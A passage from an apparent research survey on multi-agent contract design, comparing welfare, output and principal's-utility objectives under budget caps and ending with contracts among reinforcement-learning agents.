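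For subadditive projects with n agents, the loss from a tiny budget cut grows at least as fast as √n. In one example with 100 agents, output drops from 70 to 15 as soon as the budget cap falls below 100 percent. No shrinking procedure can keep a constant fraction of the output in these projects, so the method used to prove the equivalence fails for them.

The price of frugality is never higher for the principal's utility than for output, because she keeps a larger fraction of what a cheaper team produces. In the table above, lowering the cap from 100 to 50 percent halves output and welfare but does not reduce her utility. For submodular projects, Feldman and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the price of frugality for her utility and conjecture its exact value.

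### Subsidies

A cap above 100 percent describes a project with an outside funder. In the example with ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 9, each needs a 90 percent share to work. A cap of 180 percent lets a second agent work, which raises welfare from 1 to 2. The two agents would receive 36 in total on a project worth 20, so the funder would pay 16 for this gain.

Aharoni and colleagues show that for XOS projects, their algorithm still works when the cap is above 100 percent but a fixed amount below 200 percent. It finds a team that gives the principal a profit of at least a constant fraction of the best welfare under that cap, so the team needs no subsidy. A funder who adds somewhat less than the project's whole value can therefore raise the best welfare by at most a constant factor.

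The limit of 200 percent comes from how the proof treats expensive agents. If the cap is 180 percent and one member needs 95 percent, no other member can need more than 85 percent, so each of the others would leave the principal at least 15 percent of what they produce alone. At 200 percent, two members could both need almost everything, so the proof could not rely on any such minimum share.

For submodular projects, relaxing the limit to any fixed higher cap raises the best welfare by at most a constant factor. The splitting argument that bounds the welfare–utility gap by 5 extends to higher caps, and each additional 50 percentage points adds at most 3 to the bound. The best welfare is therefore at most 11 times what the principal can keep without a subsidy under a cap of 200 percent, and at most 59 times under a cap of 1,000 percent.

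With a subsidy cap of 900 percent, the planner can hire all ten agents in the example and reach the full unconstrained welfare. With n agents, that welfare can be n times what the principal can keep, so no constant bounds this ratio when subsidies grow with team size.

Without a cap, one demand query returns the planner's best team. Feldman and colleagues point out that with value queries alone, no fast algorithm can even approximate it for submodular projects unless P = NP. Under a cap of 100 percent, value queries are enough for a constant-factor approximation. The cap makes the problem easier because it excludes teams whose welfare is a small difference between a large value and a large cost, except those that rely on one expensive agent.

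Output is again the simplest case. Rescaling works for caps above 100 percent too, so the factor of 48 holds under any subsidy.

### One agent with two ways to work

The equivalence assumes that agents either work or shirk. A follow-up, *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025), shows that it can break if just one agent can choose between two ways of working. In that case, if the project is submodular and has a cap below 100 percent, no fast algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor for any BEST objective, even with demand queries and random choices.

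A small version of the project has a cap of 50 percent. Ten ordinary agents can each add 1 at a cost of 0.0001, up to a combined limit, so each needs a 0.01 percent share. A specialist can take a good action, which adds 50 at a cost of 24.975, or a bad action, which usually adds 2 at a cost of 0.75.

The specialist needs a share of 49.95 percent to cover the cost of the good action, which leaves 0.05 percent, enough for exactly five ordinary agents. At this share he only breaks even on the good action, while the bad one brings him 0.4995 × 2 − 0.75, or about 0.25. Even with the whole 50 percent, he would get only 0.025 from the good action. So he takes the bad action, and output is at most 7.

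The exception is one secret group of five ordinary agents. When exactly these five work, the bad action adds only 1.5. It would bring the specialist 0.749 at a cost of 0.75, so he prefers the good action, and output is 55. To get a good result, an algorithm has to find this group. A value query reveals nothing about its members unless it is for exactly these five together with the bad action. Demand queries are no better, because 12 value queries are enough to answer any of them. Ten ordinary agents form only 252 groups of five, but a hundred form about 10^29 groups of fifty. If the ordinary agents and the bad action add even less, the ratio, here 55 to 7, can be made as large as one likes.

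All the arguments that shrink the team rely on the remaining agents staying willing to work when others leave. Here, the specialist stops taking the good action if any of the secret five stops working, so the principal can't cut the team's pay and still keep a reasonable part of its output.

Dütting and colleagues had earlier found a constant-factor algorithm for submodular projects whose agents have many actions, but only for the principal's utility and without a cap. Raising the cap to 100 percent in the example shows why the problem doesn't arise there. The costs in the construction rise with the cap, so the specialist must now be paid almost the whole value to take the good action. The secret team would leave the principal with nothing, so she loses nothing by missing it. But that team's output is as high as before, so a planner who maximises output still wants it, and no constant-factor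 guarantee is possible for output even with a cap of 100 percent. The example doesn't show whether such a guarantee is possible for welfare, because the good action now costs almost as much as it adds. The algorithm for the principal's utility doesn't automatically give a guarantee for welfare either, because the gap between the two can grow with the number of actions.

Feldman and colleagues also find that the equivalence holds for projects with gross substitutes. These are submodular projects in which raising the prices of some actions never makes a buyer drop an action whose price has stayed the same. They include additive projects and the clinic with limits on nurses and doctors. In these projects, agents with any number of actions stay willing to work when colleagues leave. Constant-factor algorithms that use only value queries also exist for every BEST objective under every cap up to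 100 percent.

For agents with several actions, their definition of BEST also requires that the objective never fall when agents do more. They say welfare clearly meets this condition, but welfare falls when an agent takes an action that costs more than it adds. The proof still seems to hold, because it uses the condition only where an agent himself prefers the larger set of actions. If he gains from doing more while receiving only part of the value, welfare rises as well.

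For additive projects, output, welfare and the principal's utility can each be brought as close to the optimum as desired under any cap, even when agents have many actions. With a single agent, a planner who cares about output or welfare should give the agent the largest share the cap allows, since a higher share never reduces either one.

### Two agents with many actions

The secret group is hard to find only if there are many agents. In *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) study small teams whose members have many actions. They consider only the principal's utility, with no cap, and find that the problem is already hard with two agents.

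Ezra and colleagues use critical contracts in their analysis, which consist of the smallest shares that support a particular combination of actions. The principal's best contract is always a critical contract, so she could find it by listing them all and working out the best equilibrium for each. This can fail because there are too many critical contracts, because they are hard to find, or because a contract has many equilibria and the best one is hard to identify. For each obstacle, they find a kind of project in which it is the only obstacle.

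| Kind of project | Only obstacle | Limit with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Too many critical contracts | No finite factor, unless P = NP |
| Fixed contributions with limits | Choosing the best equilibrium | No scheme gets arbitrarily close, unless P = NP |
| Gross substitutes | Finding the few critical contracts | No factor below about 1.016 without exponentially many queries |

The algorithm for complements also helps with budgets. When there are few critical contracts, it finds the best contract by first computing the highest output available at each total share. A planner with a budget cap could use these results to find the highest output she can achieve.

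They also settle a question about subadditive projects with n agents, where the best possible factor for the principal's utility was known to lie between √n and n. Their algorithm achieves a factor of the order of √n by trying each agent alone and then equal pay for small groups. With 10,000 agents, it divides them into groups of 100 and offers everyone in one group a 0.25 percent share, for a total of at most 25 percent. If no agent produces much alone, the agents in the best team must have low costs, because their shares add up to at most 100 percent. Shares of 0.25 percent are then enough to get a good part of some group's output.

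Their argument compares the result with the best team's output, not just with what the principal would keep from it, so it extends to welfare when agents either work or shirk. The planner's best team has at most one member who needs more than half of the value, and the algorithm tries that agent alone. The other members' output is at most on the order of √n times what the principal gets from the algorithm's contract. The welfare–utility gap for subadditive projects must therefore also be on the order of √n.

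### When individual results are visible

In all of these models, the principal benefits from any share she doesn't promise to an agent, because she keeps that part of the value. Sumit Goel and Wade Hann-Caruthers drop this assumption in *Optimality of weighted contracts for multi-agent contract design with a budget* (2024). Each agent has a separate task that succeeds or fails, the principal sees every result, and she has a fixed sum for rewards. She wants the agents to succeed as often as possible and does not care how much of the sum she spends. She is like a planner who maximises output under a cap, except that her budget doesn't depend on what the project turns out to be worth.

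Suppose the principal has 10 to spend on two agents, and each succeeds half of the time if he works and never if he shirks. If she offers each of them 5 for a success, an agent who works earns 2.5 on average. She could instead promise the whole 10 to whoever succeeds, split equally if both do. An agent who succeeds then gets 10 if the other fails and 5 if the other succeeds, so if both work, each earns 3.75 on average. Both agents have more reason to work, and she never pays more than 10. Her average spending rises from 5 to 7.5, which would matter to a principal who could keep the money she didn't spend.

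Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the best contracts in their model always pay out the whole budget if anyone succeeds, and that the principal needs to consider only contracts that divide it among successful agents according to fixed weights and priorities. The minimum-share formula does not apply, because she can reward each agent for his own result. Free-riding in the earlier sense also disappears, since shirking lowers an agent's chance of being paid however well his colleagues do.

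## Why most research maximises the principal's utility

For XOS projects, fast algorithms can now get within a constant factor of the optimal welfare, output or principal's utility. Most new papers on teams still maximise the principal's utility, as most have done since computer scientists began studying the subject.

### The objective in the main papers

Babaioff and colleagues set the pattern in 2006. They asked which contracts maximise the principal's expected utility, and called this "our problem in this paper". They also defined welfare, but used it only to measure the loss from hidden effort, relative to effort that someone could dictate. They did not look for contracts that maximise welfare when effort is hidden.

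Fifteen years later, in *Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2021) studied a single agent who can do any combination of tasks, and again looked for the contract that is best for the principal. They then used the same objective for teams in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, and later for teams whose members have several tasks each.

In their December 2024 survey, Duetting and colleagues describe a good contract as one that does well on both welfare and revenue, their word for the principal's utility. According to Aharoni and colleagues, Duetting and colleagues also posed the design of welfare-maximising contracts as an open question in the survey. Aharoni and colleagues' own paper on it had first appeared a month before the survey, and Feldman and colleagues followed in 2025 with *Budget-Feasible Contracts*, which they wrote independently.

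The later papers on teams mostly went back to maximising the principal's utility. One of them, *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026), studies how much a principal should tell her agents about the project.

| First version | Paper | Objective | Place of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Babaioff and colleagues, *Combinatorial agency* | Principal's utility | Measures the loss from hidden effort |
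| 2021 | Dütting and colleagues, *Combinatorial Contracts* | Principal's utility | None in the stated problem |
| 2022 | Dütting and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Contracts* | Principal's utility | None in the stated problem |
| 2024 | Dütting and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* | Principal's utility | A ceiling to compare her utility with |
| 2024 | Aharoni and colleagues, *Welfare and Beyond* | Welfare, then output | The main goal |
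| 2024 | Duetting and colleagues, the survey | Reviews others' work | An open question for teams |
| 2025 | Feldman and colleagues, *Budget-Feasible Contracts* | A broad class of objectives | One of the goals |
| 2025 | Chen and colleagues, *Fair Team Contracts* | Principal's utility | None in the stated problem |
| 2026 | Feldman and colleagues, *Equal-Pay Contracts* | Principal's utility | A secondary result |
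| 2026 | Ezra and colleagues, *Sources of Complexity* | Principal's utility | None in the stated problem |
| 2026 | Dütting and colleagues, *Transparency in Team Contracts* | Principal's utility | A corollary |

### Welfare was too easy with one agent

Aharoni and colleagues give the only explicit explanation for the neglect of welfare, and they hedge it with "possibly". With one agent, giving the agent the whole value maximises welfare, so the principal's utility was the only non-trivial objective. Researchers may have kept that objective when they moved on to teams.

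This explanation fits the papers from 2021 onwards, which began with one agent and added more, but it fits earlier work less well. Holmström's 1982 paper was about efficiency in teams, and Babaioff and colleagues studied teams from the start. In 2006, fifteen years before *Combinatorial Contracts*, they could have asked how to maximise welfare under hidden effort.

Welfare is also easy to maximise with one agent only because he works out the best set of tasks himself. Given a share α of the project's value, he picks the tasks that maximise α × value − cost. This is a demand query in which each task's price is its cost divided by α, so at a share of one half, a task that costs him 10 has a price of 20. The planner can give him a share of 1 and let him answer that one query. The principal has to know how his answer changes as the share rises. Dütting and colleagues show that it changes at most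 about n² times for n tasks if the tasks are gross substitutes, so she can check every change. For submodular projects it can change exponentially many times, and finding her best contract is NP-hard.

### The principal writes the contract

Babaioff and colleagues treat the principal's problem as their own because she designs the contracts. Economists usually do the same. A natural defence is that she would never offer a contract that leaves her with nothing, however much welfare it would create. None of the authors gives this as the reason for neglecting welfare, so it is an inference.

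The defence shows that the principal must get something, which is a much weaker requirement than that she gets as much as possible. Suppose that, in the example of ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 1, the principal could earn 20 by doing something else. She would accept any team that leaves her at least 20. A planner could then hire seven agents, who create a welfare of 63 and leave her 21. If she chose the team herself, she would hire five, keep 25 and create a welfare of 45. A planner can therefore aim for welfare, subject to the constraint that the principal gets at least what she could earn elsewhere.

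The case for maximising the principal's utility is strongest when a firm designs its own contracts, but someone other than the principal may set the terms. In online labour markets, the platform controls the pricing rules and usually treats welfare as a primary concern, according to *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021).

### The principal's optimum as a proxy

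In XOS projects, the best welfare is at most a constant multiple of the principal's best utility, so a researcher might study her utility and apply the results to welfare as well. This can justify choices made since November 2024, but it cannot explain earlier ones, because nobody knew before then that the gap was constant.

In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues study a principal who knows something that affects how much each agent's work adds, such as the state of the market, and decides how much to reveal before the agents choose their effort. They prove that if the agents are substitutes, revealing everything always earns her at least three quarters of what she could get from the best combination of secrecy and pay. They then use the constant-factor gap between the principal's utility and welfare to conclude that full transparency is also approximately optimal for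 welfare.

A planner and a principal can still have very different views on transparency. Suppose a hundred agents can work on a project at a cost of 0.0025 each. One of them, chosen at random, will add 50.5 to the project's value, and the others will add 0.5 each. If the principal doesn't reveal which one, every agent expects to add 1 and will work for 0.25 percent of the value. She hires all hundred for 25 percent of the total value of 100 and keeps 75.

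If she announces the name, that agent works for almost nothing, but the others now know that they add only 0.5 and need 0.5 percent each. She hires about half of them and keeps about 56.6, roughly three quarters of what she would keep without the announcement, which is close to the worst case. Welfare falls from 99.75 to about 75 because she hires fewer people. Even the higher shares add up to less than 50 percent, so a planner would hire all hundred either way and the announcement would not reduce welfare.

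The proxy works better for algorithms. The same paper gives a method for submodular projects that gets within a factor of 2.311 of the principal's best utility using only value queries; the previous best factor was 6.128. Since the gap is at most 5, the method also gets within a factor of about 11.6 of the best feasible welfare, which improves on the factor of about 19 calculated earlier. The proxy fails for projects with complements, where the gap is unbounded.

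### Convenience and habit

Simplicity is probably another reason, although nobody states it. A single formula, (1 − total shares) × f(S), describes the principal's whole problem, whereas a planner's problem needs both a formula and a separate feasibility constraint.

The field is also small, and its papers build closely on one another. Michal Feldman is an author of eight of the eleven papers in the table, and Inbal Talgam-Cohen is an author of two of the other three. A researcher who wants to show that a factor has fallen from 258 to 3.287 has to use the same objective as the earlier paper. Even Aharoni and colleagues, who are mainly interested in welfare, report that their algorithm lowers the factor for the principal's utility.

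### Auction theory began with welfare

Aharoni and colleagues point out that researchers understood how to maximise welfare in auctions much earlier than how to maximise the seller's revenue. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by lying about what the item is worth to them. The item therefore goes to the person who values it most, and the seller needs to know nothing about the bidders beforehand. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to more complicated decisions in the early 1970s. Roger Myerson's 1981 theory of revenue requires the seller to have beliefs about how much each bidder might be willing to pay.

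Contracts with one agent work the same way, since only the principal needs to know the values and costs. But while Vickrey's rule still works with a hundred bidders, two agents cannot each receive a share of 1. Auction theorists could therefore build on a simple, general solution for welfare, whereas contract theorists had one that worked only for a single agent.

Contract researchers nevertheless borrowed many tools from work on welfare in auctions. Economists and computer scientists had used demand queries and gross substitutes to study how to maximise total value when dividing items among bidders. Dütting and colleagues applied both to maximising the principal's utility.

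### Arguments for welfare, and replies

Aharoni and colleagues argue that welfare is the right goal for non-profit projects, with government contracts as their main example. A government that hires a team to clean up a river should care about both the river and the burden on the workers, and a payment from one citizen to another is not a loss in itself.

Governments pay with taxes, which discourage work and trade. In the river project, this is a reason to hire slightly fewer people, but it does not make the principal's utility the right objective. Suppose that raising a dollar costs society an extra 20 cents, and that the project has ten possible agents who each add 10 at a cost of 1. Hiring all ten creates a welfare of 90 and requires 100 in pay, so the damage from taxes is 20 and the net gain is 70. Hiring five, as a principal would, creates 45 and requires 25 in pay, for a net gain of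 40. The planner would still hire nine agents if the damage were 50 cents per dollar, and would hire only four or five if it were a full dollar.

A charity's objective depends on what the project is for. If a charity runs a shop to pay for a shelter, the shop should keep as much money as possible, so the principal's utility is the right objective for the shop. The charity may want the shelter to house as many people as possible, which makes output the shelter's objective. Aharoni and colleagues mention public institutions that maximise output within a budget. Welfare fits a non-profit project only if its owner also counts the cost of the workers' effort.

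Their last argument is that critics see utility-maximising contract design as a framework that principals might use to exploit agents. They do not say who the critics are. The project with ten agents gives the worry some support, since the five agents the principal hires get a total of 20 after their effort costs, while the ten a planner hires get 90.

Maximising the principal's utility is usually defended on the grounds that nobody in these models is worse off for accepting a contract, since an agent could always shirk and collect his share. A stronger defence is that maximising welfare does not protect agents either, because a dollar adds the same amount to welfare whoever receives it. In the project that is worth 100 only if all ten agents work, the planner and the principal choose the same team, and the minimum shares pay each agent exactly his cost. Protecting agents requires a rule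 about their pay, as in the work of Chen and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues on fair and equal pay, where fairness is a constraint and the principal's utility remains the objective.

The principal's optimum is also useful to people who do not share her goal. To predict how many people a firm will hire, or how much welfare will be lost if nobody intervenes, a regulator has to work out what is best for the firm.

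### Several principals, one agent

When an agent works for several principals, a researcher has no single principal's utility to maximise. Economists call this common agency, as when a manager answers to many shareholders or a host looks after holiday flats for several owners. Alon and colleagues chose welfare as their objective and left revenue for later work, noting that revenue may need a new definition in this setting.

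Principals can free-ride on one another much as agents do. Suppose ten owners share a property manager. Extra effort costs him 11 and is worth 10 to each owner, so it would raise welfare by 89. But no owner would pay 11 for a gain of 10, so if each expects the others to offer nothing, nobody offers anything and the manager does not make the effort. Alon and colleagues study standard contracts, in which each principal names a payment for each outcome. In one example with n principals, the worst equilibrium yields only about 1/n of the highest welfare. In another, even the best equilibrium yields only about half.

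Their alternative follows the auctions of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Each principal reports what every outcome is worth to her, and her payment depends on the outcome and the other principals' reports. They find the only family of contracts that gives every principal a reason to report honestly and always leads the agent to maximise welfare.

These contracts can leave the agent unpaid, as in the example of the ten owners. The manager's effort is worthwhile even if one owner gains nothing from it, because the other nine gain 90. Her report therefore does not affect what the manager should do. Her payment cannot depend on her report either, or she would report whatever made it smallest. She will not join if she gains nothing and has to pay, so her payment must be zero even when she gains 10. The same is true of all ten owners, so nobody pays the manager. Only the threat of a fine could then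 make him work, and limited liability rules out fines.

Alon and colleagues prove that in some settings, including some with a single principal, no contract in the family satisfies both limited liability and voluntary participation by the principals. They give a fast algorithm that checks whether a given setting allows such a contract, and another that computes the payments if it does. They leave open whether a contract with both properties could always get close to the highest welfare.

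### Several principals and several agents

Shi, Lavi and Zhang (2026), in *BROCADE*, study m principals, each with a private value for the success of a common project, and a team of n agents who choose whether to work on it. A broker collects money from the principals and pays it to the agents, so each principal and agent don't have to negotiate a separate payment. The contract can also exclude a principal from the benefits of success, which gives principals a reason to contribute.

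They call their goal welfare maximisation, but the quantity they maximise is

total value of the principals who are not excluded × chance of success.

This leaves out the cost of effort, so in this report's terms it is closer to output than to welfare. An agent whose work adds 1,000 at a cost of 999 counts as adding the full 1,000.

Shi and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal in which nobody is excluded and the agents receive a certain budget. All their contracts make honest reporting the best choice for every principal. A contract has a balanced budget if the broker never pays out more than it collects. Their results are for XOS projects in which every extra worker raises the chance of success.

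| Contract | Budget in the ideal | Factor in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, budget may not balance | Sum of all the principals' values | Constant |
| Fixed rules, balanced budget | At least the largest single value | No finite factor, even with two agents |
| Random choices, balanced budget | At least the largest single value | At least of the order of n |
| Random choices, balanced budget | A quarter of the best fixed-price revenue | At most of the order of log m |

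The best fixed-price revenue is the most the broker could collect by charging the same price to at least two principals. If three principals value success at 10, 8 and 3, a price of 8 brings in 16 from two of them and a price of 3 brings in 9 from all three, so the best fixed-price revenue is 16. The ideal in the last row has a budget of 4.

The contract that achieves the last row divides the principals into two groups at random. It calculates how much a fixed price would raise from one group, sets that amount as a toll for the other group, and uses the toll as the agents' budget. Principals cannot lower their own toll by understating their values, because it depends only on what the other group reported.

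The table shows how much is lost when principals' values are private. When one principal's value is known, a planner can get within a constant factor of the best output on XOS projects without overspending. When several principals have private values and the budget must balance, no contract with fixed rules can guarantee any fraction of the ideal in the second row.

### Principals who work together

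*Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) studies principals who share what they see and maximise their total utility. Each has her own project with the same agent, for example when the departments of an organisation use one web designer.

Suppose a hundred departments each need a page, and a good page is worth 6. Ordinary work costs the designer nothing and produces a good page one time in six. Careful work costs him 4/3 and produces one half the time. To get careful work, a department on its own must pay him two thirds of a good page's value, which leaves it with 1 on average, the same as if it paid him nothing. The hundred departments therefore keep 100 in total, although careful work on every page would create welfare of about 167.

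Together, the departments could promise him a single payment of 132 if at least 40 of the pages turn out well. If he did only ordinary work, he would expect about 17 good pages and would almost certainly get nothing. His best response is to do careful work on 88 or 89 pages, which gives him about a 92 percent chance of being paid. After his costs, he expects to keep less than 3. The departments keep about 156, and welfare is about 159.

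The departments gain because a hundred results reveal far more about the designer's effort than one does. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that for any project, a large enough number of identical principals can keep almost all of the highest welfare. They also prove that two identical principals can sometimes keep almost n times as much together as they would separately, but never more than n times, where n is the number of actions the agent can choose for each project. Cooperation doesn't help if the principals use only linear contracts, because each could offer the same share alone. Finding the best joint contract is NP-hard when the principals' projects differ.

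As the number of identical principals grows, the contract that is best for them comes close to maximising welfare, but the agent gets almost none of that welfare. Anyone worried about exploitation would prefer separate contracts that pay the designer for careful work, which leave him about 67.

### Separate tasks and envy

In *Welfare in Envy-free Contracts*, Chen, Chen and Yamashita (2026) also give welfare as their goal. Their principal assigns each task to at most one agent and offers that agent a share of the task's reward. A contract is envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's task and pay. The principal can see whether each task succeeds, so agents cannot free-ride. If each agent takes at most one task and the contract need not be envy-free, she can find the best assignment with a standard matching algorithm.

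Envy makes welfare harder to maximise because the pay that one agent needs can attract another. Suppose a translation is worth 100 if it succeeds. Ida would succeed with probability 0.9 at a cost of 60, and Jon with probability 0.3 at a cost of 10. Welfare would be 30 with Ida and 20 with Jon, so a planner would prefer Ida. She needs two thirds of the reward to cover her cost, but Jon would expect 20 − 10 = 10 from the task at that share, so he would envy her if he had no task. To avoid envy, the planner would have to give the translation to Jon, who needs only a third.

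She could hire Ida if there were another task that gave Jon a utility of at least 10. But the pay for that task might attract a third person, who would then need a task too, and so on. Chen and colleagues show that when each agent takes at most one task and could profit from at most two, these chains have a tree-like structure that lets an algorithm maximise welfare in polynomial time. If agents could profit from three tasks, the problem is NP-hard. If agents can take several tasks and there is no limit on how many they could profit from, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best welfare unless P = NP.

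Welfare is easier to maximise than the principal's utility in one version of their model, where every agent is equally likely to succeed at every task and all tasks have the same reward. In this version, a fast algorithm maximises welfare however many tasks interest each agent, while maximising the principal's utility remains NP-hard.

### Contracts among AI agents

Some researchers who train AI agents have used contracts to raise the agents' total reward, which they treat as welfare. Aharoni and colleagues cite such work as another reason to study welfare-maximising contracts. An early example, *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), lets agents propose binding transfers of reward to one another before a game starts. A contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it.

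A simple example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two agents loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is always better for each agent, so both defect and lose 2. Now suppose they agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. An agent whose partner cooperates then loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent loses 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Both agents therefore cooperate, and their total loss falls from 4 to 2.

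Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see the whole state of the game and can propose a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium in which nobody relies on empty threats maximises total reward. The agent who proposes the contract gets the entire gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can ask for a signing fee of 1. The other agent then loses 2 in total, the same as without a contract, and the proposer loses nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues note that this split is clearly unfair in some settings but would not matter in others, such as a fleet of robots that must agree on where to go.

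These contracts avoid the limits that Holmström found for teams because they can depend on what each agent did and impose fines. A principal can do neither when effort is hidden and agents have limited liability.

The experiments also included training groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In one, each agent can invest up to 1 in a common fund that grows by 20 percent and is then split equally. With eight agents, an investor gets back only 0.15 of each unit, so nobody has a reason to invest, although everyone would gain 0.2 if all invested fully. In a more complex game called Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns nothing. A contract can pay an agent for each stretch of river it cleans. After a fixed amount of training with the paper's method, agents in the complex games did about as well as a single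 controller trained to choose everyone's actions for the highest total reward, and sometimes better.
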